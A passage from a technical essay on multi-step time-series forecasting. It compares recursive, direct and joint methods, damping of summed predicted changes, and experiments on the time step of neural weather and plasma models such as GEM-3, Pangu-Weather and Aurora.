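If the latest reading is 10 units above average, the monthly model forecasts 8.55 units above average. The daily model, applied 30 times, forecasts 10 × 0.947³⁰, or about 1.9. Both forecasts include a factor of 0.9 for true persistence over the month. The monthly model applies the noise factor of 0.95 once, while the daily model applies it 30 times, which reduces the forecast by a factor of 0.95³⁰, or 0.21.

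Shrinking once is correct because a reading 10 units above average contains, on average, 9.5 units of signal and 0.5 units of instrument error. After the first step, the input is a forecast and contains no new instrument error, but recursion still applies the same correction another 29 times.

A forecast that multiplies the latest deviation by b has a squared error of 1 − 2 × 0.855b + b², as a share of the variance of the readings. The next table applies this formula to recursive forecasts of the same date, one 30-day month ahead.

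| Sampling interval | Steps | Multiplier b | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 0.855 | 0.27 |
| 10 days | 3 | 0.772 | 0.28 |
| 5 days | 6 | 0.662 | 0.31 |
| 1 day | 30 | 0.193 | 0.71 |
| 1 hour | 720 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

Here error grows with the number of steps even though clock time stays fixed. The hourly model forecasts the long-run average and does not use the latest reading. Its sensitivity is below 1, so its errors are bounded, but they can be as large as those of a forecast made with no information.

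The extra error comes from combining fine steps and recursion with a model that ignores instrument error. A direct forecast, which regresses the reading 30 days ahead on today's reading, has a slope of 0.855 and a squared error of 0.27, the same as the monthly model. A daily model that allows for instrument error by averaging recent readings, as in the earlier random-walk example, does better still, with a squared error of 0.24 when the parameters are known and the record is long.

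Checking one-step accuracy would give little warning of the problem. One day ahead, the daily AR(1) has a squared error of 0.10, against 0.07 for the model that allows for noise. Both are well below the monthly model's one-step error of 0.27, so a forecaster who chose a sampling interval by one-step error would pick the daily one. The calculation assumes that errors in neighbouring readings are unrelated. If a sensor's errors lasted for days, they would add to the covariance as well as the variance, and the daily slope would shrink less.

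*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for linear systems. If the forecaster observes the whole state without noise, a recursive one-step model has the lowest error in large samples. If part of the state is hidden or the readings are noisy, and the model uses only the latest reading, the recursive forecast has the largest remaining bias of the three methods the paper compares.

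A hidden variable can also make the slope too large. In one of their examples, both variables have a persistence of 0.9 per step, but the hidden one also affects the observed one. The one-step slope fitted to the observed readings approaches 0.99. After 30 steps, the recursive forecast retains 72 percent of a deviation from the mean, while on average only 17 percent remains in the readings. I calculate from their equations that the forecast's squared error is about 1.27 times the variance of the readings, which is worse than forecasting the mean.

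The forecaster's slope is also uncertain when the record is finite. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error this adds to a recursive forecast is roughly its one-step value times an amplification factor. For the AR(1) the factor is h²φ²ʰ⁻², which also made the estimation error rise and then fall in the earlier example. In the paper's simulations, the formula matched the measured errors closely when there was almost no measurement noise. It became less reliable as the noise grew, because the estimated coefficients were then biased as well as uncertain. Recursive forecasts tended to do better when shocks to the process were large, and direct forecasts did better when measurement noise dominated.

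### Summing predicted changes

Many forecasting methods predict the changes in a series instead of its levels, and then add the predicted changes to the last observed value. Differencing removes a wandering level from the data, which makes the model easier to fit. However, an error in any predicted change stays in all later levels, so the sensitivity of each level to an error in the previous one is exactly 1.

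Yang (2026), in *Leaky-Integrator Reconstruction*, tested this on twenty series, including share indices, cryptocurrencies, electricity use, weather and road traffic. For each series, Yang trained nine models to predict the next change from the previous 96 and ran them recursively for 336 steps. Yang measured error as the absolute error in the level divided by the standard deviation of the training data, averaged over all 336 steps and then over the series.

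A linear autoregression had an error of 0.80, and DLinear, a largely linear model, had an error of 0.90. The errors of the seven nonlinear neural networks ranged from 1.6 to 3.8. A very small bias in the predicted changes is enough to cause such errors. If every predicted change is too high by 0.6 percent of a standard deviation, the predicted level is too high by an average of one standard deviation over 336 steps.

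The networks did worst on the four series with little or no trend: electricity, traffic, weather and temperature. Their average error there was 3.5, compared with 1.6 on the twelve financial and commodity series. If a series is normally distributed and its behaviour doesn't change, always forecasting its long-run average gives an error of about 0.8. Such a series tends to return to its average, but a forecast made by adding up predicted changes does so only if the model predicts the right reversals.

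Yang tested whether the excess error came from feedback, since each network was predicting from its own earlier output. The test used a procedure called *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts every change from the true preceding changes. This removes the feedback but keeps the summation. It cannot be used for forecasting in practice, because it requires data from after the forecast origin. For three of the networks, the average error was 2.3 with teacher forcing and 1.8 with recursion. Because the excess error remained without feedback, Yang concludes that the summation causes it.

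The difference between 2.3 and 1.8 is less certain than the conclusion. The main results for the same three networks average 2.4 under recursion, and results for the worst network varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4. Feedback may do some harm, but Yang suggests that it can also reduce the error, because the networks' predicted changes tend to shrink as they run on their own output.

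### Damping the sum

Yang reduces the influence of old changes without retraining the model. If s is the running total of predicted changes, the usual method adds each new change to s, whereas the damped method first multiplies s by a factor γ below 1. This lowers the sensitivity from 1 to γ. With γ = 0.9, independent errors in the predicted changes accumulate to an RMSE of at most 2.3 times their one-step size.

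With this one value of γ, the errors of the seven networks fell by 43 to 75 percent, to between 0.87 and 0.97. The average improvement grew from about 3 percent over 24 steps to 51 percent over 336 steps, as expected if the damping removes accumulated error.

Damping also removes real movement. If a series rises by 1 unit per step and the model predicts this perfectly, the undamped forecast rises by 336 units over 336 steps, while the damped one levels off after rising 10 units. On the S&P 500 index of US shares, damping raised the networks' average error from 0.90 to 0.96. It raised the error of the linear model, which had no excess to remove, by 9.3 percent. Over 24 steps, three of the models did slightly worse with damping, by at most 11 percent.

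Even after damping, all seven networks had a larger average error than the undamped linear model. Yang also found that the error changed little once γ was below about 0.9. At γ = 0 the forecast is the last observed value plus a single predicted change, which is almost a naive forecast. Much of the improvement may therefore come from keeping the forecast near the last observation, and a comparison with the naive forecast would test this.

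The forecasts ran for the same number of steps in every series, but those steps covered different lengths of time. With readings every ten minutes, 336 steps cover 56 hours; with daily values, they cover 336 days. Yang's averages combine these horizons. The data include two electricity transformers at both hourly and 15-minute intervals, but 336 steps cover 14 days of the hourly series and only three and a half days of the 15-minute series. The results therefore show that summed errors grow over many steps, but they do not show whether the same model would forecast a given date better with fewer, longer steps. Experiments that vary the time step of weather and plasma models test this.

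The damping factor has the same ambiguity. With γ = 0.9, a predicted change takes between six and seven steps to lose half its effect, which is just over an hour for ten-minute readings and nearly a week for daily ones. A ten-minute model would need a γ of about 0.9993 for the effect to fade as slowly as it does in the daily model.

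## Direct and joint forecasts of many steps

A recursive forecast runs its model once for every step, and each run can add error. Covering the same H steps in fewer runs, or in one, limits how much model error compounds but leaves irreducible error unchanged. The best forecast of a random walk 12 steps ahead has an MSE of 12σ² whether it takes twelve runs or one. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Multi-Step Estimation for Forecasting*, divide the errors of recursive and direct forecasts into their sources, and the term for future shocks is the same in both.

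### Four alternatives to recursion

A *direct forecast* uses a separate model for each step. To forecast month 12, the forecaster fits a model that predicts each value in the record from data at least twelve months older. No forecast serves as an input, so an error in one forecast cannot affect another. However, each model is trained only on its own target, which must lie within the record, so models for later steps have fewer training examples. With 120 months of data and 12 past values as inputs, a one-step model has 108 examples and a 24-step model has 85. The separate forecasts may also be inconsistent, for example by showing a jump between months 11 and 12 unlike any in the record.

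A *joint forecast* uses one model with H outputs, like the cement-plant model that predicted all 60 minutes at once. The outputs share most of the model's parameters, so data about one step help it predict the others. But every training example needs all H future values, and a longer forecast requires a new model. If the model outputs a separate range for each date, the forecaster also cannot build a joint band from those ranges.

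A compromise is to forecast in *blocks*. For example, a model forecasts the next 30 days, then uses those forecasts as inputs to forecast the following 30. This covers a year in 13 runs instead of the 365 needed when forecasting one day at a time, though errors can still pass from one block to the next.

The horizon can also be an input to the model. Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, write the forecast for step h as

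θ₁φ₁(h) + θ₂φ₂(h) + … + θ_Kφ_K(h)

The curves φ depend only on h, and a network calculates the weights θ from past data. The forecaster can compute a forecast for any single horizon, including half a step or a horizon beyond the training range, but must assume that combinations of K curves can describe every likely future. In simulations of five processes, Wolff and colleagues trained such models on steps 1 to 12 and tested them up to step 24. Beyond step 12, the models' RMSE was 3 to 6 percent lower than that of recursive forecasts.

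| Method | Models to fit | Successive runs for 365 days | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 365 | Model error feeds back |
| Direct | 365 | 1 | Less precise estimates, no link between days |
| Joint | 1 | 1 | Fixed length, fewer training examples |
| Blocks of 30 days | 1 | 13 | Some feedback between blocks |
| Horizon as input | 1 | 1 | Relies on a limited set of curves |

The 365 direct models can run at the same time, so together they count as one sequential run, but the forecaster must train and store all of them.

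### The usual claim about bias and variance

Forecasters commonly say that recursive forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts more variance. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and variance is the error from estimating parameters on a limited sample. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, give the standard reasoning for autoregressions. If the one-step model includes enough past values, both methods converge on the same forecast as the sample grows, but the recursive method needs less data to get close to it. If the model includes too few, the direct forecast's error in large samples is usually lower and never higher.

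For the monthly AR(1) with φ = 0.9, σ = 1 and a known mean, the table gives the MSE that estimation from 50 months of data adds, according to large-sample formulas.

| Months ahead | Irreducible MSE | Added by recursive estimation | Added by direct estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 4.84 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 5.23 | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| 48 | 5.26 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

At long horizons the true slope is almost zero. The recursive model's slope is also close to zero, because it is a number below 1 raised to a high power. A direct model has no such constraint, so chance patterns in the sample affect its slope at every horizon. Daily data from the same 50 months would not reduce the added MSE of 0.72 in the direct forecast for twelve months ahead, because neighbouring daily examples overlap almost completely.

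Green and colleagues question the usual claim by dividing forecast error into three parts. *Noise* is the irreducible error. The *structural gap* is the squared difference between the best possible forecast and the best forecast the method could produce with any parameter values. *Estimation variance* is the squared difference between the method's best forecast and the fitted model's forecast.

### The amplification factor

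The amplification factor introduced earlier relates the estimation variance of a recursive forecast to that of the one-step forecast. Suppose the one-step forecast is b₁ times the latest value plus b₂ times the one before. Applying it twice gives a two-step forecast with weight b₁² + b₂ on the latest value and b₁b₂ on the previous one. If b₁ is wrong by a small amount δ, these weights are wrong by about 2b₁δ and b₂δ. The amplification factor combines rates of change like 2b₁ and b₂ with the uncertainty of the estimates and the typical size of the inputs.

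With only one past value, the two-step factor is 4φ². This factor is 3.24 when φ is 0.9 and 0.64 when φ is 0.4, so recursion can either amplify or reduce estimation error.

Green and colleagues give a formula for the estimation variance of the direct forecast that treats the forecast errors in the training data as independent. For φ = 0.9, it gives 1.81 times the one-step value, compared with 3.24 for the recursive forecast, so the direct forecast would be much more precise. But successive two-step errors share a shock, and accounting for the resulting correlation raises the direct figure to 3.43. This is slightly above the recursive figure, as the standard argument predicts for a correctly specified model.

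### Is recursion inherently more biased?

For linear models that use two past values to forecast two steps ahead, Green and colleagues prove that the structural gap is the same for direct and recursive forecasts. To match a direct forecast with weights a₁ and a₂, the recursive model needs one-step weights b₁ and b₂ that satisfy b₁² + b₂ = a₁ and b₁b₂ = a₂. Substituting one equation into the other gives b₁³ − a₁b₁ + a₂ = 0, and a cubic equation always has at least one real solution. The result does not hold with one past value, because the recursive model's two-step weight is then b², which cannot be negative. A recursive model therefore cannot match the weight of −0.5 that a direct model could use for a series that tends to reverse every two steps.

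One-step training may not find a suitable recursive model even when one exists. In the earlier noisy-sensor example, a daily coefficient of 0.9948 applied 30 times would give the correct monthly slope of 0.855. Fitting the model to one-day errors instead gives a daily coefficient of 0.947, however long the record. The recursive forecast is therefore poor even though the structural gap is zero. Under the three-part split, this failure counts as estimation variance, although more data would not reduce it.

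For nonlinear models, either the recursive or the direct method can have the larger structural gap. Recursion has the smaller gap for the logistic map, 4x(1 − x), because a quadratic one-step model can reproduce the map exactly, so applying the model twice is exact too. The two-step relation is a fourth-degree polynomial, and the best quadratic direct forecast of it is a constant 0.5, the long-run average. Even with unlimited data, the direct method does no better than always predicting that average unless the forecaster chooses a more flexible model.

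Green and colleagues also tested small neural networks on ETTm1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes. The networks had two hidden units and used the latest 50 readings to forecast two steps, or half an hour, ahead. With 50 random starts for each sample size, the recursive network had a lower average error than the direct one, but its error varied more from start to start. Green and colleagues interpreted this as the recursive network having lower bias and higher variance, the reverse of the usual claim.

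This is weak evidence about ordinary recursive forecasts. The recursive network was trained to minimise its two-step error, whereas the usual method minimises one-step error, and the "direct" network was a joint model that output both steps. The variance here is also the spread of the test error between random starts, not the spread of the forecasts themselves. The experiment does show that feeding a forecast back need not increase bias if training accounts for the feedback.

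### Evidence from economic series

Marcellino and colleagues found that recursive forecasts were usually more accurate than direct ones on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. They forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, mostly from 1979 onwards, and fitted each model only to data available at the time. The gains from recursive forecasting were modest but grew with the horizon, as in the AR(1) table above. Econometricians had long expected direct forecasts to do better in practice, because simple autoregressions are unlikely to be correctly specified.

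Wages, prices and money were exceptions, for which direct forecasts beat recursive ones from models with few past values, but not those from models with many. These series seem to depend on values from many months back, which a short model leaves out. Adding past values to the one-step model worked at least as well as switching to direct forecasts. Using theory and simulations, Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann similarly conclude in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems* that recursive forecasts do better with small samples and long horizons, and that direct ones may do better when the model's dynamics are wrong.

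Clements and Hendry used simulations, with 10,000 samples per case, to find which kinds of model misspecification make direct estimation worthwhile. Direct estimation had a significant advantage only when the series contained a random-walk component whose persistence the forecaster estimated and the model also omitted a negative moving-average term. A random walk measured with noise contains both terms. When both conditions held, the MSE of direct forecasts at four steps was about a fifth lower than that of recursive forecasts. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, likewise conclude that direct estimation improves accuracy in finite samples only if the model is misspecified and the series is non-stationary.

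The noisy sensor is consistent with this, even though the series is stationary and the direct forecast is still far better. Its daily φ is 0.9965, so over a few years of daily data it behaves much like a random walk. Finer sampling brings any AR(1) with positive φ closer to a random walk, so the case for direct forecasts may be stronger for daily data than for monthly data on the same quantity.

McElroy (2015), in *When are Direct Multi-step and Iterative Forecasts Identical?*, shows that direct and iterative forecasts differ mainly in how forecasters fit the parameters. Given the same linear model, the same parameters and an infinitely long past, the two methods give identical forecasts, because today's best forecast of tomorrow's best forecast for Friday is today's best forecast for Friday. With a finite record the forecasts can differ, but McElroy found little discrepancy even in very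 small samples. Most of the difference in accuracy arises because, when the model is wrong, the parameters that minimize one-step errors differ from those that minimize multi-step errors. Fitting to multi-step errors also tends to produce more conservative forecasts.

### Training a recursive model on several steps

If the way a recursive model is fitted matters more than feeding its forecasts back into it, a forecaster can keep the model and train it on its errors several steps ahead. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines how far ahead the training should reach. Its theory covers chaotic and periodic systems that are fully observed and have no random shocks.

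They prove that parameters fitted over a long horizon also work well over a short one, whereas parameters fitted over a short horizon can forecast badly at later steps. But long training horizons make good parameters harder to find, because the training error rises and falls more often as the parameters change, and a search that moves step by step towards lower error can stop at a poor solution. In a chaotic system, the number of these rises and falls grows exponentially with the clock time of the training horizon, at a rate set by the Lyapunov exponent. In a periodic system, it grows in proportion to that time.

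In experiments on four simulated systems, the test error first fell and then rose as the training horizon grew. The best training horizon was longer than one step and usually differed from the test horizon. The same was true for simulated weather, sea surface temperatures and Amazon's share price, although the share-price results varied widely. In a simulated food web, more computing time made longer training horizons worthwhile, so a quick trial may lead a forecaster to choose too short a horizon. Gradually lengthening the horizon during training beat one-step training and, for periodic systems, also beat the best fixed horizon.

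### Recent comparisons

Some recent evidence favours recursion. In *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts*, Huang (2026) forecast weekly syphilis cases in Japan's 47 prefectures one to four weeks ahead. The recursive version simulated 1,000 future paths from a one-week model. The direct version was a single network that took the number of weeks ahead as an input. Huang compared them using the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS and is lower for better forecasts. The recursive version scored better at every horizon, with 0.510 against 0.515 at one week and an average of 0.518 against 0.521 over the four weeks.

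The recursive version's advantage over the direct one was 1 percent at one week, where it feeds no forecasts back, and 0.6 percent on average, so the difference cannot come from recursion alone. The direct network had to fit four targets at once, which may have made it less accurate on each. Huang made this comparison while developing the model and on only one disease. An ensemble of Temporal Fusion Transformers, another type of network, forecast all four weeks directly and scored 0.509, better than this recursive version. Later changes to the recursive model's inputs, training and predictive distribution lowered its score from 0.518 to 0.505, a larger improvement than its original advantage over the direct version.

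Wolff and colleagues found the opposite on 16 datasets from forecasting competitions, containing more than 100,000 series. They tested each forecasting method with four types of network, keeping the number of parameters equal. The methods differed most on hourly series forecast 48 hours ahead. There, the RMSE was 18–49% of the naive forecast's for joint forecasts, 28–69% for direct ones and 68–100% for recursive ones, depending on the type of network. For yearly series forecast at most six steps ahead, the differences were smaller, and recursion sometimes did best.

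A classical ARIMA model, which fits an ARMA model to the changes in a series, reached 20 percent on the same hourly data. ARIMA forecasts are recursive, but this one beat three of the four joint networks. The recursive networks' poor results therefore reflect how they learned one-step changes more than any unavoidable loss of accuracy from taking 48 steps.

Across all datasets and networks, the method that takes the horizon as an input had a lower error than recursion in 58 of 64 comparisons and a lower error than joint forecasts in 40. Its average advantage over joint forecasts was 2.6 percent. In these tests each curve φ was a table with one entry per whole step, so the model was in effect a joint forecast built from 16 shared patterns. The results support sharing information between steps, but the tests did not cover forecasts at fractions of a step.

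### More outputs and longer blocks

When a joint model's errors are correlated across horizons, 365 outputs provide less than 365 times as much information per training example as one output. Wolff and colleagues calculate how many independent horizons the outputs are worth, assuming that the correlation between two errors depends only on the time between them. If that correlation is 0.72 for horizons a month apart and falls geometrically, a one-year forecast with 4 quarterly outputs is worth 2.3 independent horizons. With either 12 monthly or 365 daily outputs, it is worth about 2.6, so dividing the year more finely adds very little information for training.

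The same trade-offs apply to *foundation models*, which are large networks pretrained on many different series. Wolff and colleagues write that current ones, including Chronos and TimeGPT, either produce a fixed set of steps or run recursively. Longer output blocks reduce the number of recursive runs. With a block of 64 values, a 336-step forecast takes 6 runs, and the forecaster discards the surplus values at the end.

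The noisy sensor example shows roughly how long a block needs to be. Suppose a daily model outputs a block of days, using the correct direct slope for each, and takes only the last day of the block as its next input. Its forecast for day 30 then matches that of the earlier recursive model whose sampling interval equals the block length. The squared error is 0.71 with one-day blocks, 0.31 with five-day blocks and 0.27 with a single 30-day block. Five-day blocks remove about nine tenths of the avoidable error, so there is little reason to output the whole month at once. These figures assume the forecaster knows the slopes. With a short record, estimated slopes for distant days are less precise, and a block of intermediate length could have the lowest total error.

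## Experiments with the time step of weather and plasma models

A forecaster can also cover the same period in fewer runs by lengthening the time step. Whether this helps depends on how much harder a longer step is to learn. Weather and plasma researchers have tested this by comparing forecasts for the same moment from models with different time steps.

### Why a learned model can take long steps

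A physics-based model uses the values in neighbouring cells to calculate how fast each grid cell is changing, then advances the whole grid by a short time step. In the simplest schemes, a wave must not cross more than about one cell per step. If it does, the calculation misses effects arriving from further away, and numerical errors grow without limit. Vlasiator, which simulates the solar wind flowing around the Earth's magnetic field, has cells 600 km wide and a step of 0.035 seconds, so anything slower than about 17,000 km per second crosses less than one cell per step. Weather models use schemes that relax the limit, but their steps are still only minutes long.

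A neural network learns from pairs of states a fixed time apart and maps the earlier state directly to the later one, without computing the states in between. Holmberg, Zaitsev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deterministic and probabilistic neural surrogates of global hybrid-Vlasov simulations* that such a model is statistical, so the solver's stability limit does not apply to it. Its time step can be any length at which the relation between the two states is still learnable.

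FourCastNet, an older network than Pangu-Weather, took 6-hour steps and needed 28 runs for a seven-day forecast. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Pangu-Weather*, argued that this repetition was one reason why neural networks still lagged behind physics-based models. They trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours and always used the longest step that fitted into the remaining time, so a seven-day forecast takes seven runs. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 56-hour forecast, which takes five runs: two of 24 hours, one of 6 hours and two of 1 hour.

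Pangu-Weather's five-day error for the 500-millibar surface was 36 percent below FourCastNet's. Pangu-Weather also handled the atmosphere in three dimensions, which FourCastNet did not, so the comparison does not show how much the longer steps contributed.

Pangu-Weather combines networks with different time steps, so a 24-hour forecast takes one run but a 23-hour forecast takes six: three of 6 hours, one of 3 and two of 1. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) warns that switching between networks can produce unphysical jumps. *Improving predictions of convective storm wind gusts through statistical post-processing* reports a sawtooth pattern in the skill of gust forecasts based on Pangu-Weather and attributes it to this mixture of steps. The pattern suggests that error depends on the steps used as well as the lead time, since skill would decline smoothly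 if only lead time mattered.

### GEM-3: one set of weights, five step lengths

The weather model GEM-3 uses one network for every step length. The step length is an input that adjusts each layer of the network, and it is chosen at random for each training example. Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, could therefore run the same weights with steps of 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours. They work for Salient, a company that sells forecasts, so they have an interest in showing that GEM-3 performs well. This interest matters more for their comparisons with rival systems than for their comparison of step lengths within GEM-3.

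The step-length tests used a 1-degree grid and 37 starting dates in 2025. Over the first 15 days, steps of 3 to 24 hours gave broadly similar CRPS values, though 3- and 6-hour steps did slightly better than 12- and 24-hour steps in the first week. Forecasts with hourly steps were much worse and clearly drifted from the second day.

For longer horizons, Levang and colleagues recorded when each forecast's CRPS became worse than that of a climatological baseline, which uses only past weather for the time of year. This is a good test of model error because a well-calibrated probabilistic forecast would score the same as climatology even after chaos had removed all useful information about the starting state. A model that scores clearly worse must be adding errors.

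GEM-3 stayed better than climatology for longer when its time step was longer. It did so for about three months with 24-hour steps, but for only 10 days with 1-hour steps.

Counted in runs, however, the hourly forecast lasted longer, at 240 against about 90 for the daily one. A single hourly step therefore adds less error than a daily one. If the drift simply adds up, an hourly step adds about three eighths as much error, but it would have to add only a twenty-fourth as much for the two forecasts to last the same number of days. This is the unfavourable case of the step-size condition derived earlier, in which the one-step error shrinks more slowly than the step.

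Training may explain part of the gap. The last stage of training used forecasts of 12 consecutive steps, which cover 12 days with daily steps but only 12 hours with hourly steps, so training did much less to correct slow drift in the hourly forecasts.

Levang and colleagues also trained separate models for steps of 1, 6 and 24 hours. The results depended on the step:

- **1 hour:** The shared model was very slightly worse for the first few steps but then accumulated much less error than the model trained only on hourly steps.
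- **6 hours:** The two models were nearly identical over 15 days.
- **24 hours:** The model trained only on daily steps was better for about seven days, after which the two performed equally well. It also nearly matched the 6-hour forecasts.

Both hourly models need 24 runs a day, so the number of runs cannot explain the difference between them. Training on several step lengths mainly reduced drift in the average state of large regions, but the shared model also added some unrealistic small-scale variation, which built up over time.

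Another change slowed the drift with the same number of runs. GEM-3 subtracts the normal value for the date and hour from temperature, pressure and the height of pressure surfaces before passing the data to the network, and adds it back afterwards. This helped most with steps of 1 and 6 hours and barely changed the error of the first step.

Longer steps had stopped helping by 48 hours, when all the models Levang and colleagues trained did significantly worse than models with 24-hour steps. Adding 48-hour examples to the shared model also worsened its forecasts at other step lengths, especially 24 hours. They argue that too much happens in two days, including two full cycles of day and night, for the network to represent in one application. GEM-3's attention layers also combine information only from nearby parts of the grid. A larger network, or one that connects distant regions directly,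 might manage longer steps.

### A plasma model with steps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds

The plasma experiment avoids one complication of weather forecasting because its target comes from a deterministic simulator, Vlasiator. Holmberg and colleagues trained a network to imitate Vlasiator using four 800-second simulations that differed in solar wind density. The training data contained one snapshot per second. Vlasiator takes about 860 internal steps to simulate 30 seconds. Its output is the truth in this experiment, so taking many steps does not in itself create forecast error.

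The network receives only summary quantities, such as density, temperature and average velocity, which makes prediction harder. Two plasmas can have the same values for all of these and still develop differently because their particles have different distributions of speed. Some of the error may therefore come from missing information and some from the fitted network.

Holmberg and colleagues trained versions of their model with steps of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, which need 30, 15 and 10 runs for a 30-second forecast. For the longer steps, they kept only every second or third snapshot, which reduced the training data to a half or a third. They gave all three versions the same number of training updates.

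The 2- and 3-second versions still accumulated less error for every variable shown, except at a few early lead times. In this experiment, running the model fewer times reduced the error more than the loss of training data increased it. The 1-second version also forecasts times that the others skip.

The 116 forecasts are limited evidence because they overlap heavily and all come from the last minute of the same four simulations. The main model's training included sequences of up to four steps. If all three versions followed that schedule, the longest training sequences covered 4 seconds for the shortest step and 12 for the longest, the same imbalance as in GEM-3. The longest step tested was 3 seconds, so the experiment does not show how long a step must be before it makes forecasts worse.

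### Small steps against one big step

Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, compared more extreme time steps. A "small-step" network predicted one hour ahead and ran recursively, so a ten-day forecast took 240 runs. The "big-step" alternative predicted each of about a dozen horizons, up to ten days, directly. Both used the same simple design, with about 2 million parameters and a 5-degree grid.

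In forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar surface for 2018, the big-step networks had lower average absolute errors at every horizon beyond 12 hours. At seven to ten days, their error was about 120 metres, compared with about 200 metres for the small-step network. When Kieu reduced the five input variables to one, the small-step network's error rose to nearly 300 metres after four days, while the big-step networks' errors barely changed.

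Neither method was useful at ten days. Kieu gives the natural variability of this height as about 100 metres, so forecasting the long-run average would have done at least as well as the big-step networks. The small-step network did worse than chaos alone would explain, since error from chaos would level off at roughly 140 metres.

Kieu concludes that large steps should remain better even with more sophisticated models, but the experiment cannot establish this. Kieu tested no recursive model with a step of 6 or 24 hours and trained the hourly network only on its one-hour error. GEM-3's results suggest that either a longer step or training on errors beyond one hour could have removed much of the recursive model's disadvantage. The ten-day network also did not fully converge in training, a sign that direct forecasts become hard to fit at that range.

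### Does the number of steps cause instability?

If the number of steps caused instability, models with the same time step should break down after about the same simulated time. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight weather models for two years each, in 2,920 steps of 6 hours, in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*. No model can predict the weather on a particular day two years ahead, so they tested whether the simulated weather stayed realistic.

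They looked for three kinds of failure. In a "blow-up", the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially. In a loss of seasonality, the simulated fields stray too far from normal conditions for the date. In the third, features smaller than about 400 km become unrealistically strong. The table gives the day on which each of the first two kinds of failure occurred for the 500-millibar surface.

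| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | None in 730 days | None in 730 days |
| SFNO | None in 730 days | None in 730 days |
| DLESyM | None in 730 days | None in 730 days |
| Pangu-Weather | None in 730 days | 137 |
| GraphCast | 326 | 165 |
| FuXi | 158 | 147 |
| AIFS | 21 | 588 |
| FourCastNet | 12 | 18 |

All eight models used the same time step, but FourCastNet failed after about 50 steps and three others never blew up or lost the seasons. Of those three, only Aurora also passed the small-scale test for this surface. AIFS could blow up long before it lost the seasons because the blow-up began near the poles and hardly affected the global pattern. Pangu-Weather settled into an unchanging state, probably because it does not receive the date as an input.

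The models also responded differently to random noise in the starting state. Aurora and SFNO removed much of the noise and went on to produce realistic weather, in Aurora's case even when the starting state was a picture of a cat. A model that damps small disturbances can run for thousands of steps without blowing up. In GraphCast, the effect of the noise grew exponentially, and a model that amplifies small disturbances in this way soon fails.

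To isolate the effect of the time step, Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of Aurora with steps of 6 and 24 hours on two grids. All four versions remained stable for four simulated years, although the 6-hour versions took about 5,800 steps and the daily versions about 1,460. The daily versions kept the seasons better, as both passed the seasonality test for the full four years, while the 6-hour versions failed it for temperature at 100 millibars, high in the atmosphere, after 101 and 145 days.

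Changing what the model predicts had a larger effect. When a small Aurora with 6-hour steps learned to predict the change in each variable instead of its next value, its surface temperatures blew up after 72 days. This resembles the accumulation of summed changes that Yang found in other series. But the same change made SFNO more accurate, perhaps because SFNO has a direct connection from its input to its output. Removing that connection raised SFNO's error on validation data by only about 5 percent, yet its surface temperatures lost their seasonality after 78 days, so one-step accuracy is a poor guide to long-run stability.

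In a similar case, two trained versions of DLESyM, a model of the atmosphere and ocean, differed in stability. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) ran 200 simulations of 90 years each with the newer version, or about 131,000 six-hour steps per run. About 14 percent of the runs became unstable. The original version, started from the states that had led to these failures, showed no instability in the first 100 years. The two versions had nearly the same design, although the newer one predicted one variable fewer. These results suggest that a model's training and design largely determine whether it becomes unstable, although more steps give it more chances to do so.

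### Replacing hundreds of steps with one

Martin and colleagues used the stable DLESyM runs to train "student" networks that forecast weeks ahead in a single step. One student predicts average conditions in the fourth week, a forecast that takes DLESyM 126 steps. Another predicts a four-week average centred 12 weeks ahead, which takes DLESyM 392 steps.

They first tested the students on a DLESyM simulation kept out of the training data. DLESyM also forecast this simulation from the same slightly inaccurate starting states, but with no model error, because the simulation was its own. The students' average CRPS was within 3 to 7 percent of DLESyM's. The recursive forecast was therefore at no disadvantage, even over 392 steps, when its model was exact. However, neither method had much skill to lose, since both were only slightly better than a probabilistic climatology.

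A model with a long time step needs far more training data than one with a short step. Forty years of weather contain many examples of how one day leads to the next, but few independent examples of how one season leads to another. A student model trained on 40 simulated years soon began to overfit, meaning that it learned chance patterns in its sample. Training on 11,000 years instead lowered the CRPS for surface air temperature four weeks ahead by 14 percent. Variety also mattered, as 40 years' worth of data drawn at random from the whole collection gave a lower validation error than 100 consecutive years.

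To forecast real weather, Martin and colleagues adjusted the four-week student to ERA5 and tested it on data from 2018 to 2022. Averaged globally, it scored slightly worse than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, which must calculate every intermediate state. A simple linear model trained on both simulated and real data did better than the student network. The linear model beat the European ensemble over North America and Eurasia but did worse over central Africa and the tropical oceans. Removing the intermediate steps therefore did not greatly improve accuracy at four weeks, where little predictable signal remains for any method.

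### Fine steps early, coarse steps later

Coarse time steps lose detail in time and often a little accuracy early in the forecast. They can also blur detail in space, because they lengthen the training horizon. A network trained on squared error learns to forecast an average of the possible outcomes. Small weather features become unpredictable within hours, so the network smooths away more of them as the training horizon grows. Training a short-step model on long sequences has the same effect.

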